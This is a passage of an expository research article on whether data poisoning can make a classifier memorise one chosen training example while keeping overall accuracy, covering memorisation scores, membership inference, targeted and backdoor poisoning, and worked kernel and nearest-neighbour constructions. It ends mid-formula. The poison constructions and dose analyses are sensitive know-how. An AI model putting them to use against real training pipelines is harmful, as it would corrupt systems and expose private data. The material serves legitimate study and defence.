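# Can data poisoning make a model memorise one chosen example without lowering its general accuracy, and how to test it

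## Data poisoning and what memorisation studies measure

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wishes. Most research on it concerns attempts to make a model wrong, either in general or on particular inputs. A less familiar possibility is that an adversary could make a model memorise the label of one chosen example without changing its accuracy on everything else. Judging whether this can happen requires a precise definition of "memorise". Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Memorization in deep learning* that researchers have defined the word in inconsistent and sometimes contradictory ways.

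A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers build one by running a training algorithm on a training set, which is a collection of inputs paired with labels. The algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. Developers then measure test accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled examples kept out of training. Two runs on the same data rarely produce the same classifier, because the algorithm starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Claims about how a training set affects a classifier's answer on a single example therefore have to be about probabilities across many seeds.

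### What poisoners aim at

An attacker can poison a spam filter that keeps learning from the mail it receives. Someone who wants to make the filter useless can send it spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail, and its owner eventually switches it off. A fraudster might instead want one particular message, such as a fake invoice to a certain accountant, to reach the inbox, and would not mind if the filter worked perfectly otherwise. A spammer might also teach the filter that any message containing some odd phrase is harmless, then put that phrase in every message.

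*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning into three kinds: indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's error on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning changes its answer on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model give a label of the adversary's choice to every input that carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides the field in almost the same way, and one of the early attacks it describes floods the training data with legitimate-looking words.

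Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on an indiscriminate poisoning project that gives website owners links to an endless supply of faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. NIST notes that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in routine monitoring of accuracy, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) explains that a targeted attack leaves overall performance largely intact, so the usual metrics don't reveal it.

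In a targeted attack, the target is the one example that the adversary wants the model to treat differently, and a poison is any training record that the adversary adds or alters to achieve this. The simplest poison is a mislabelled copy, which has the target's input and a wrong label. According to NIST, an adversary who controls the labels can make the model learn the wrong label by inserting several such records. In many real systems, however, someone other than the adversary does the labelling, so researchers now mostly study clean-label poisons, which are slightly altered inputs whose labels look right to a human.

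All of these attacks cause the model to make errors on some inputs. Making it memorise a correct label is a different aim, but the existing categories don't exclude it. Cinà and colleagues list attacks on a model's availability and integrity, as well as privacy violations, in which the attacker seeks information about the system, its users or its data. Memorisation matters to privacy because a model that has memorised a record tends to reveal that the record was in its training set.

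### The memorisation score

The definition that most of this literature now uses comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Informally, a model has memorised an example's label if it gets the label right with the example in the training set and would probably have got it wrong otherwise. For an input x with label y, the memorisation score is

P(model gives x the label y, with the record in the training set) − P(model gives x the label y, with the record left out)

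where both probabilities run over the randomness of training. Suppose that a training set contains an odd photograph of a bobsled. An experimenter trains 100 models with the photograph, each from its own seed, and 95 of them answer "bobsled". The experimenter then removes the photograph, changes nothing else, trains 100 more, and only 20 of those answer "bobsled". The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised above some fixed constant such as 0.5, so this one qualifies. An ordinary bobsled picture might give 0.99 and 0.97, for a score of 0.02. The models fit both pictures, but they needed to see only the odd one.

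*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score really measures whether a model can generalise to an example it has not seen. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman's scores fall into two groups. The paper's own measure, the accuracy with which a network can learn random labels for each picture, roughly follows a bell curve and does not correlate with Feldman's scores. The arithmetic supports this criticism, because modern networks fit nearly all their training labels. The first probability in the subtraction, from models trained with the record, is therefore close to 1 for almost every record, and the score depends mostly on the second, from models trained without it. The score is still useful because it isolates what the record's presence changes, but it can rise because models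 without the record got worse at the example, even when nothing has changed in the models trained with it.

The same subtraction measures the influence of a training record on a different example. It takes the probability that the model labels the other example correctly when the record is in the training set, and subtracts that probability when the record is left out. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) describes memorisation as self-influence, the case in which the two examples are the same. Influence can be negative, as when a training record makes the model more likely to mislabel a neighbouring input.

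*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) treats memorisation as a property of a single record and overfitting, the failure to do as well on new data as on the training set, as a property of the whole model. People often equate the two, and they are related. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score, in expectation over training sets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 89% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.11. The gap would be the same whether every record scored 0.11 or 11% of records scored 1 and the rest scored 0. In a training set of 50,000 records, raising one record's score from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.00002, too little to notice in an accuracy figure.

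Usynin and colleagues go further and deny that memorisation reduces to overfitting at all, because memorising some examples improves accuracy on new ones.

### What networks memorise, and why

Neural networks have ample capacity to memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. A small version of Google's Inception network reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The experimenters did not retune the training procedure, and random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. When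 they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. One exception was AlexNet, an older network, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

How networks store such labels is less clear. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that a network can need to see an example fewer times to memorise it completely when the dataset is larger, even if the examples share no structure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network stores each example as an independent entry in a lookup table.

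Feldman's long-tail theory offers an explanation of why training methods tuned for accuracy on new data let networks memorise. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, viewpoint and setting. In a training set of n records, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If one of these makes up about 1/n of all data, more examples of it will turn up later, and memorising the label of the single record will improve accuracy on them. If it is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. An algorithm cannot tell from a single record which case applies, so it has to memorise both kinds to be sure of getting the useful ones.

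He considers 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only ones from their subpopulation. Each of these that an algorithm fails to fit lowers its expected accuracy by at least about 0.47/n, where n is the number of records. An algorithm that doesn't fit them well ends up roughly 7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy.

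The argument also partly covers mislabelled records. If a mislabelled record has many correctly labelled neighbours, the algorithm can infer the right label, so memorising the error is unnecessary and may do harm. The algorithm cannot tell from the data that a label is wrong when the record is isolated. Feldman adds that in most benchmarks errors are few and fall mainly on atypical examples, so practitioners have ended up with algorithms that memorise quite aggressively. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, is more cautious, warning that memorising errors can degrade a model when the noise rate is high and that it is unclear how far these theoretical settings extend to more typical datasets.

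Feldman and Zhang (2020) followed the theory a year later with evidence from real images, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of three image collections to estimate the memorisation score of every training record. On ImageNet, about 32% of records scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6, so the memorised records contributed more to accuracy than average ones. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training records scored above 0.25. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, showed far less memorisation.

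The theory also predicts that a memorised record helps the model classify a few particular new examples. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Distinct test examples in them | Share of the test set | Test examples with only one such training record |
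|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs cut test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some of this effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in one session. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those were mostly between images that looked alike but did not come from the same set.

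Records with scores near 0 are typical of their class, and those near 1 are atypical, ambiguous or plainly mislabelled. This follows almost inevitably from the definition of the score. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a strange record labelled "chair": a network trained on the record can learn to answer "chair", but one trained without it has no basis for that answer. A mislabelled record gets a high score because the rest of the data supports another label, and a rare one because the rest of the data contains little information about it, so the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

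### Memorisation depends on the other records

If a record scores high because the rest of the data fails to predict its label, then changing the rest of the data should change the score. The clearest experiments on this come from privacy research and use membership inference, which uses a trained model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training set. A common method compares the model's confidence on the record with that of in-models, which trained with the record, and out-models, which trained without it. This is closely related to the memorisation score, since a record is easy to detect if training on it greatly changes the model's answer. The test's true-positive rate is the share of members it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Random guessing makes the two rates equal, so a good test finds many members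 at a very low false-positive rate.

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, ran membership inference on every training record of CIFAR-10, using 200,000 trained models. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the test identified 1.5% of members. When they set aside the 5,000 records that were easiest to detect, the same test identified only 0.1% of members among the other 45,000. They then deleted the 5,000 and trained new models on the rest. The true-positive rate was 0.6%, rather than the expected 0.1% or so, because removing the most exposed records had made some of the previously safe ones detectable.

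They then tested other explanations. Deleting 5,000 random records, or the 5,000 hardest to detect, left the curves nearly unchanged, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. They also ruled out duplicates and statistical noise. Finally, they tested whether the deletions had freed up a limited capacity for memorising by replacing the deleted records with 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This did not protect the remaining 45,000 records. Unusual records seem to affect another record's exposure only if they are near it.

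The neighbourhood that affects a record's exposure can be small. Deleting all 5,000 outliers had raised the test's average advantage (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) from 0.42 to 0.80 on the ten records whose exposure grew most, excluding any with duplicates. Deleting just 25 records, chosen separately for each of the ten, achieved more than half of that rise. The effect was smaller for other records. The same treatment raised the advantage from 0.34 to 0.42 for ten random records and from 0.02 to 0.14 for ten of the safest.

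Later work has found the same dependence in other settings. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) cites experiments with approximate unlearning, which tries to remove a record's effect from a trained model without retraining it. In those experiments, two recent methods increased leakage for more than half of the remaining records. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured how the training texts of a small language model influence one another. Texts with near-duplicates had much lower self-influence, yet an attacker could still extract them, or come close to it. A low memorisation score therefore does not prove that the content is absent from the model, because the model may have learned it from another record.

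An outsider can rarely delete other people's records but can often add some. Carlini and colleagues remark that adversarial additions also change a record's exposure, as earlier attacks on single records had found. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since tested additions that lower exposure and additions that raise it, using 48 target images on CIFAR-10. Adding eight near-duplicates with the target's own label cut the average advantage of membership inference on the more exposed targets from 0.55 to 0.11. Adding records with a conflicting label raised it by 0.24, and the networks' overall accuracy stayed stable while their accuracy on the targets fell.

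## Stating the claim so that an experiment can refute it

Liu and colleagues added conflicting labels around their targets, which made each target's record easier to detect and the target itself harder to classify. Whether the networks memorised the targets better or worse depends on what "memorise" means. Someone who wants to "force the model to memorise the target" could want any of three results. The model might give the target its correct label (fitting), its answer might depend more on the target's own record (a higher memorisation score), or it might give the target a wrong label the adversary chose (targeted misclassification). One set of poisons can cause one of these results and prevent another, so an experiment has to measure them separately.

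### A formula for each reading

Take a target with input x and correct label y, and an adversary who adds k poisons. Let p_in(k) be the probability, over random seeds, that an in-model gives x the label y, and p_out(k) the same probability for an out-model. Without poisons these are p_in(0) and p_out(0). Let w_out(k) be the probability that an out-model gives x the adversary's wrong label, y'. Then:

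- Fit gain = p_out(k) − p_out(0)
- Memorisation score with k poisons = p_in(k) − p_out(k)
- Memorisation gain = [p_in(k) − p_out(k)] − [p_in(0) − p_out(0)]
- Misclassification gain = w_out(k) − w_out(0)

Fit gain uses out-models because in-models usually fit the target already. Misclassification gain also uses out-models, because most misclassification attacks aim at an input outside the training set.

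Feldman and Zhang's influence formula is defined for any labelled input, and it can also be applied to the poisons as a group. Fit gain is the poisons' influence on x with label y, and misclassification gain is their influence on x with label y'. Memorisation gain is how much the poisons change the influence of the target's own record. Measuring it therefore takes four groups of models, trained with or without that record and with or without the poisons. Liu and colleagues trained the same four groups with near-duplicates in place of poisons. Their "interaction" is the memorisation gain computed on a continuous confidence score instead of on labels.

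### Correct copies and mislabelled copies

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies poisoning that makes other people's training records easier to detect. Its adversary needs to maximise the difference that the target's record makes to the model. Adding copies of the target with a given label is the obvious way to make a model store that label, but it works against this aim. With enough correctly labelled copies, the model classifies x correctly and confidently whether or not the target's own record was in the training set, so the two cases become harder to tell apart.

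The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Poisons (invented figures) | p_in | p_out | Fit gain | Memorisation score | Memorisation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.97 | – | 0.02 | – |
| Correct copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mislabelled copies | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.87 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Correctly labelled copies of the target make the models fit it perfectly and remove the little dependence they had on the target's own record. Mislabelled copies raise the memorisation score from 0.02 to 0.60, but they make both in-models and out-models less accurate on the target, with in-model accuracy falling from 99% to 70%. If the wrong answers are all y', the same poisons also cause targeted misclassification in 90% of out-models.

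The formula can be rearranged so that memorisation gain equals the fall in p_out minus the fall in p_in, here 0.87 − 0.29 = 0.58. In-models for an ordinary target start at about 0.99, so improving them can contribute at most about 0.01. An adversary can therefore make a network memorise an ordinary example only by making the out-models, which are trained without its record, worse at classifying it.

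Liu and colleagues measured the effect of correct copies on CIFAR-10. They divided the difference between the average scores of in-models and out-models on the target by the spread of those scores. Exact copies cut this standardised gap from 1.34 to 0.04, and near-duplicates cut it to 0.10. The added examples raised the scores of both kinds of model, but raised those of out-models more.

The effect of mislabelled copies depends on how many there are. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studied an adversary who sees only the labels a model returns. This adversary therefore needs in-models to label the target correctly and out-models to mislabel it. Both are usually right without poisoning, but too many mislabelled copies make both wrong, and the label then reveals nothing about membership.

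An adversary who can see the model's confidence may still succeed at that point. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, the training set included 16 mislabelled copies of a picture of a ship. In-models gave the correct label a confidence of 0.4% to 28.5%, and out-models gave it at most 2.4%, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the picture had been in the training set. But both would almost always have answered with a wrong label, which puts the memorisation score near zero. Better membership inference is weak evidence of a memorisation gain unless the experimenter also reports the predicted labels.

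### Which reading fits the word

Most studies define memorisation by Feldman's score, which Usynin and colleagues also chose after reviewing competing definitions. Under this definition, the question is whether poisoning can raise the chosen example's score. Adding correctly labelled copies of the example does not raise it.

That conclusion sounds odd, since a network trained on many copies of a picture has surely stored something about it. Older usage is closer to the everyday sense. Feldman and Zhang note that earlier work informally used "memorization" to mean fitting a whole set of randomly labelled data. Tramèr and colleagues themselves write that a model trained on many correct copies "strongly memorizes" the target.

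For random labels, fitting and memorising nearly coincide. With ten classes, an out-model predicts a random label correctly about one time in ten, so a label that in-models always fit scores about 0.9. The same holds for a secret that an outsider could not guess. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, describes its attack as enforcing memorisation of a secret to which the attacker has no access. The poisons therefore cannot contain the secret, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly learned it from the victim's record. A model can fit a label without memorising it when the rest of the data already predicts that label, as it does for most photographs in a benchmark.

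Fitting is also the sensible goal for an adversary who wants a certain answer and does not care which record produced it. But the model already gives that answer for most targets, so fit gain is interesting only for targets that clean out-models usually get wrong.

Targeted misclassification fits the word "memorise" least well, because the model learns a label that is not the target's own, and the target need not be in the training set at all. It is, however, the best-studied way to change how a model treats one example. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversary who adds a correctly labelled picture to a face recognition system's training set to control how the system identifies a chosen person. The paper's stated aim of controlling the result for one input without degrading the classifier overall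 matches the second half of the claim examined here. Such attacks can show that a few poisoned examples can change a single answer, but not whether that answer depends on the target's own record.

### What counts as leaving general accuracy intact

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* defines the goal of a targeted attack as changing one prediction while leaving all others intact. No experiment could meet this condition if it is taken literally, because two clean networks trained from different seeds already disagree on some inputs. The workable version compares average accuracy with and without poisons and allows it to fall by up to some margin.

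The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because the same loss of accuracy can defensibly be described as small or large. Tramèr and colleagues poisoned 250 targets at once, which reduced CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 92% to 88%, and called the reduction minimal. Later in the same paper, they discuss a defence that reduces accuracy from 91% to 87% and compare that loss to undoing three years of progress in machine learning.

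Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed dividing the poisoned classifier's performance by the clean one's. They add that the more accurate the classifier, the smaller the drop an adversary can cause before someone becomes suspicious. A fixed ratio doesn't capture this. Falls from 99% to 95% and from 75% to 72% both give a ratio of 0.96, but the first multiplies the errors by five and the second raises them by about an eighth. Stating the margin in percentage points for a particular network and dataset is clearer. For a CIFAR-10 network with accuracy above 90%, half a point, or 50 of the 10,000 test images, is a reasonable choice.

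Damage concentrated on a few examples can still leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. If poisons ruined the model's answers on the 40 test images most like the target, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.4 points and still pass. Suciu and colleagues warn of such collateral damage, because moving a decision boundary past the target can also put other examples of its class on the wrong side. Chaudhari and colleagues found that adding poisons shifted the model's confidence on a close neighbour in much the same way as on the target, but hardly changed it on a remote neighbour.

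Their neighbours were altered versions of the target image, such as flipped or cropped ones. Bystanders near the target should instead be other photographs, because altered versions show the same object, and changing the model's output on them is part of the attack's success rather than a side effect. One suitable set is the 100 test images of the target's class that a clean network represents most similarly to the target. The margin on their accuracy, averaged over targets, could be two percentage points. It is not known whether adding mislabelled copies of the target would keep the change in accuracy within such a margin. Liu and colleagues found that adding near-duplicates changed the membership advantage of a target's two nearest neighbours in its class by only 0.01, but those near-duplicates had correct labels, and membership advantage is a different measure from accuracy.

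### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the adversary wants, knows and can do. NIST classifies attacks by these criteria, and Suciu and colleagues break down the last two further. They consider the adversary's knowledge of the input features, the learning algorithm and the training data, and its ability to change features. Published attacks differ considerably on these points. The adversary in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* knows the clean training set, the network's architecture and the training procedure, and knows that the target is in the test set. It may poison about 1% of the training data, but only with clean-label poisons. The adversary in *Truth Serum* knows the training algorithm and the data distribution, but not which records the victim drew from it. It may use wrong labels and need not hide its poisons.

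A test that could refute the claim should assume a strong adversary, because if one with extensive knowledge fails, a weaker one using the same method is unlikely to succeed. However, a success under these assumptions would give little evidence of what a real outsider could do. The assumptions for this test are as follows.

The adversary knows x and y, the architecture and the training algorithm, and can train its own models on similar data. It does not know the victim's random seed or whether the target's record is in the training set.

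The attacker adds at most 16 mislabelled copies of each target to the training set, once, before training starts. Sixteen copies are about 0.03% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attacker doesn't replace any existing images, because removing images can change how much a network memorises those that remain.

The attacker may give poisons wrong labels. A separate, harder test allows only clean-label poisons, up to 500, or 1% of the training set, in line with published attacks.

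The experimenter, not the adversary, randomly decides which models train on the target's record. Computing a memorisation score requires both models trained with the record (in-models) and models trained without it (out-models).

### The decision rule

Some targets would make a reading of the claim trivially true or impossible to confirm. In its misclassification experiments, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* discarded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and wrong label because the clean model already gave the wrong label. Likewise, a test of fitting needs targets that clean out-models usually get wrong, and a test of memorisation gain needs targets with a low initial score, since the score cannot exceed 1.

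The adversary may choose the dose for each target, within the limit, by experimenting on its own models. The experimenter then tests that dose on newly trained models, so that a dose that worked only by chance does not count as a success. Finally, the experimenter averages each quantity over the targets and computes a 95% confidence interval for each average.

The threshold is a gain of 0.5 for fitting and targeted misclassification, meaning that the poisons change the outcome in at least half of the models. The threshold for memorisation is a gain of 0.25, the score above which Feldman and Zhang treated a record as memorised. In-models must also give the correct label more than half the time, which rules out cases where excessive poisoning has made nearly every model wrong. These thresholds are conventions, and another experimenter could defend different ones if they were fixed in advance.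 A refutation applies only to the kinds of poison tried. Tramèr and colleagues designed their poisons by hand because they judged the problem of optimising them daunting, so better ones may exist.

In the table, "above" and "below" refer to the whole confidence interval. Accuracy "holds" if the drops in overall accuracy and in accuracy near the target are both below their margins, and "fails" if either drop is above its margin.

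| Reading | Confirmed | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the target | Fit gain above 0.5, and accuracy holds | Fit gain below 0.5, or accuracy fails | Anything else, such as an interval for fit gain that contains 0.5 |
| Raising the memorisation score | Memorisation gain above 0.25, p_in(k) above 0.5, and accuracy holds | Memorisation gain below 0.25, p_in(k) below 0.5, or accuracy fails | Anything else, such as a clear gain with an interval for p_in(k) that contains 0.5 |
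| Targeted misclassification | Misclassification gain above 0.5, and accuracy holds | Misclassification gain below 0.5, or accuracy fails | Anything else, such as a clear gain with an accuracy loss too close to its margin to call |

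## What simple models predict

Some classifiers are simple enough that a short calculation gives the exact predictions of the in-model and the out-model, whereas nobody can work out by hand how a neural network's prediction depends on one training record. These simple classifiers have no random seed, so each probability in the memorisation score is either 0 or 1.

### Giving one record the deciding vote

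A three-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training set and gives each new input the majority label of the three closest stored inputs. Tramèr and colleagues show how to poison it so that it labels the target correctly if and only if the target's own record is in the training set. The adversary adds three points: a copy of the target with the correct label y, a copy with a wrong label y', and a slightly altered version of the target, also labelled y'. The altered version must be closer to the target than any other training input is.

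| Target's record | Three nearest points to the target | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | The record (y), correct copy (y), wrong copy (y') | y |
| Left out | Correct copy (y), wrong copy (y'), altered version (y') | y' |

With the record present, three stored points coincide with the target, and the correct label wins by two votes to one. Without the record, the altered version takes its place in the vote, and the wrong label wins by two to one. The target's memorisation score is therefore 1.

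The method works even on records that had no influence on the classifier before poisoning. If a record sits in the middle of a large cluster of points with the same label, removing it doesn't change the classifier's answer on any input. Its memorisation score is 0, and nobody could tell from the classifier's answers whether it was in the training set. Adding three poisons raises the score to 1, the largest possible gain.

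The poisons include a correct copy because, in such a cluster, mislabelled copies alone fail at every dose. A single mislabelled copy loses by two votes to one whether or not the target's record is present, because another neighbour with the same label replaces the record if it is missing. Two mislabelled copies win by two to one in both cases. The record is redundant as long as its neighbours would vote the same way, and the three poisons work by pushing those neighbours out of the nearest three. The poisons can change the classifier's answer only on inputs that have a poison among their own three nearest points, which in a densely filled region is a small area around the target.

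Tramèr and colleagues prove a weaker result for linear support vector machines. These models separate two classes with the straight boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Only those points, called support vectors, affect the model's answers. One mislabelled poison close to the target can turn the target's record into a support vector. This requires that a straight boundary can separate the classes, and that the record protrudes from its class far enough for the boundary to move past it without crossing any other record. The adversary then detects whether the record was in the training data by measuring the distance from the boundary to the poison. The theorem establishes better membership inference but not a higher memorisation score, because it does not show that the target's predicted label changes.

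### Mislabelled copies in kernel regression

Nearest-neighbour voting is abrupt, whereas a network's output moves by degrees. Kernel ridge regression is closer to a network in this respect, and a very wide network whose weights move little during training behaves approximately like it. It represents two classes by the numbers +1 and −1, and its answer is the sign of its output. The output at an input x is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

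f(x) = a₁ s(x, x₁) + a₂ s(x, x₂) + …

where the similarity function s, the kernel, is fixed in advance. Training chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training set plus a penalty on complicated functions. The ridge λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, each record's weight equals its remaining error divided by λ, so aᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ.

Suppose an adversary adds m copies of the target's input x_t, each labelled y'. The effect on the output at any x follows in three steps.

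1. Let A be the total weight of the copies. Each copy's weight is its remaining error divided by λ, so A = m(y' − f_new(x_t))/λ, where f_new is the output after retraining.
2. On their own, the copies would change the output at x by A × s(x, x_t). This changes the errors on the existing records, whose weights adjust and cancel part of the change. What is left is A × r(x, x_t), with r(x, x_t) = s(x, x_t) − s(x, X)(S + λI)⁻¹s(X, x_t). Here X is the list of existing inputs, S is the table of their similarities to one another, and I is the identity matrix. The quantity r is the similarity between x and the target that remains after accounting for the existing data.
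3. At the target itself, f_new(x_t) = f(x_t) + A × r(x_t, x_t). Substituting this into the first equation gives A = (y' − f(x_t)) / (r(x_t, x_t) + λ/m).

The change in the output at x is therefore

r(x, x_t) / (r(x_t, x_t) + λ/m) × (y' − f(x_t)).

If the copies have different labels, their average label replaces y'. The target's own record can then count as one more copy, with the label +1.

Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, prove a version of this formula without the ridge. In their version, adding a record changes the output on that record by exactly the error the model made without it. Their proof requires that the model can fit the training set perfectly whatever the labels, which rules out two identical inputs with different labels. With the ridge, the training set can contain both the target's record and a mislabelled copy of it.

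### One dose makes the record decisive

In this example, r(x_t, x_t) = 0.5, the ridge is 0.1, and the clean output for the target is 0.9 when the model is trained without the target's record. The correct label is +1 and the poisons' label is −1. The last column gives the difference before rounding.

| Mislabelled copies | Output without the record | Output with the record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
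| 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 1 | −0.68 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 2 | −0.83 | −0.26 | 0.57 |
| 8 | −0.95 | −0.74 | 0.21 |

The predicted label depends on the record only when there is one mislabelled copy. With two or more, the model gives the wrong label whether or not the record is included, although the record still changes the output.

The record's effect on the output is how far the output would be from the correct label without the record, multiplied by the share of that distance that the record closes. The first poison increases the distance from 0.1 to 1.68 and reduces the share only from 83% to 45%, so the effect grows about ninefold. Later poisons add little to the distance, which is already close to its maximum of 2, but they keep reducing the share, to 11% at eight copies, so the effect shrinks.

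Rearranging the formula shows that the output at the target is positive when the votes for +1 outnumber the votes for −1. Each copy of the target counts as one vote, and the rest of the data counts as f(x_t) × λ / r(x_t, x_t) votes for the correct label, which is 0.18 votes in this example. The record decides the label when the number of poisons is between the rest of the data's vote count and that count plus one. Ties aside, every target that the clean model classifies correctly has exactly one number of mislabelled copies at which its record decides the label.

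A target with many similar neighbours needs a larger dose and gives a much weaker result. If r(x_t, x_t) is 0.02 instead of 0.5, as it might be with about five near-copies of the target in the training set, the existing data is worth 4.5 votes and the decisive dose is five. At that dose, the output is about −0.05 without the record and 0.05 with it. In a real network, variation between random seeds would hide a difference this small. If, for illustration, the outputs varied across seeds in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the memorisation score would be about 0.60 for the target with few similar neighbours at one copy, with in-models correct 61% of the time, and about 0.13 for the target with many at five copies. Only the first would pass the threshold of 0.25 for memorisation gain.

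Kernel regression therefore predicts that a small, well-chosen dose of mislabelled copies works on some ordinary targets, but that other targets need poisons that also displace the neighbours, as in the nearest-neighbour construction. If so, an experimenter who tries only doses of eight or sixteen could miss the effect.

### Side effects on other inputs

By the same formula, the output at any other input x moves r(x, x_t)/r(x_t, x_t) times as far as the output at the target x_t, however many poisons are used. With r(x, x_t) = 0.02 in the worked example, this ratio is 4%. The output at x moves by 0.06 with one poison, by 0.07 with eight, and by no more than 0.076 with any number. The predicted label at x can change only if the output was within 0.076 of zero before poisoning.

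One poison, however, moves the output of a near neighbour with r(x, x_t) = 0.3 by 0.95, enough to turn a confident 0.9 into −0.05. Targets in dense regions are worse in this respect too. Their closest neighbours share nearly all of their remaining similarity, so poisons that change the target's label will usually change the neighbours' labels as well.

Side effects disappear when r(x, x_t) is zero for every bystander. Similarly, in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that if clean inputs do not vary along some direction, for example because a pixel is always black, a single poison along that direction can install a backdoor in a linear model without changing any prediction on clean data.

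That guarantee does not apply to an ordinary target. An attacker can choose a backdoor trigger that lies in a direction the clean data never uses, but a target is an existing photograph made of the same features as the others. If a target did lie entirely in an unused direction, a clean linear model would have no basis for labelling it and could be right only by chance. For data without an unused direction, Peinemann and colleagues bound only the average error on clean inputs, so the damage could still be concentrated near the poison.

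*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that the average loss on clean data generally rises with the square of the share of poisoned data, if the training objective is smooth and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. This is because small movements away from a minimum have no first-order effect on the loss. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then cut this increase to a hundredth, which favours an adversary who needs only a few copies.

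In their own training runs with language models, the damage followed a fractional power of the poisoned share rather than the square law, and that power changed with model size and training time. They reproduce fractional powers in a regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. In one regime of that model, the power is always below 1, so reducing a small poisoned share reduces the damage less than proportionally. Their poisoning has no target, and the loss they track is an average, so neither law predicts what happens to the inputs around one chosen example.

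### A model based on evidence

Liu and colleagues explain their measurements on CIFAR-10 with an even simpler model. Each training record contributes evidence for or against the target's label. The target's own record contributes 1, and another record with the same label contributes between 0 and 1, depending on how closely it resembles the target. A similar record with a conflicting label contributes a negative amount. The network's confidence score on the target is an increasing function of the total evidence, plus random noise. The function flattens out as correct evidence accumulates.

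The record's effect is then how much the function rises when the total increases by 1. Near-duplicates with the correct label move the total onto the flat part of the curve, where one more record adds little. This flattening also explains why near-duplicates raise the scores of out-models more than those of in-models (by 5.45 compared with 3.10 in the measurements). Unrelated images add no evidence, so they should have no effect, and Liu and colleagues found none.

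For correct copies, they derive the curve from kernel ridge regression and obtain the formula above with a constant starting output. The record's effect after k copies, relative to its effect with none, is

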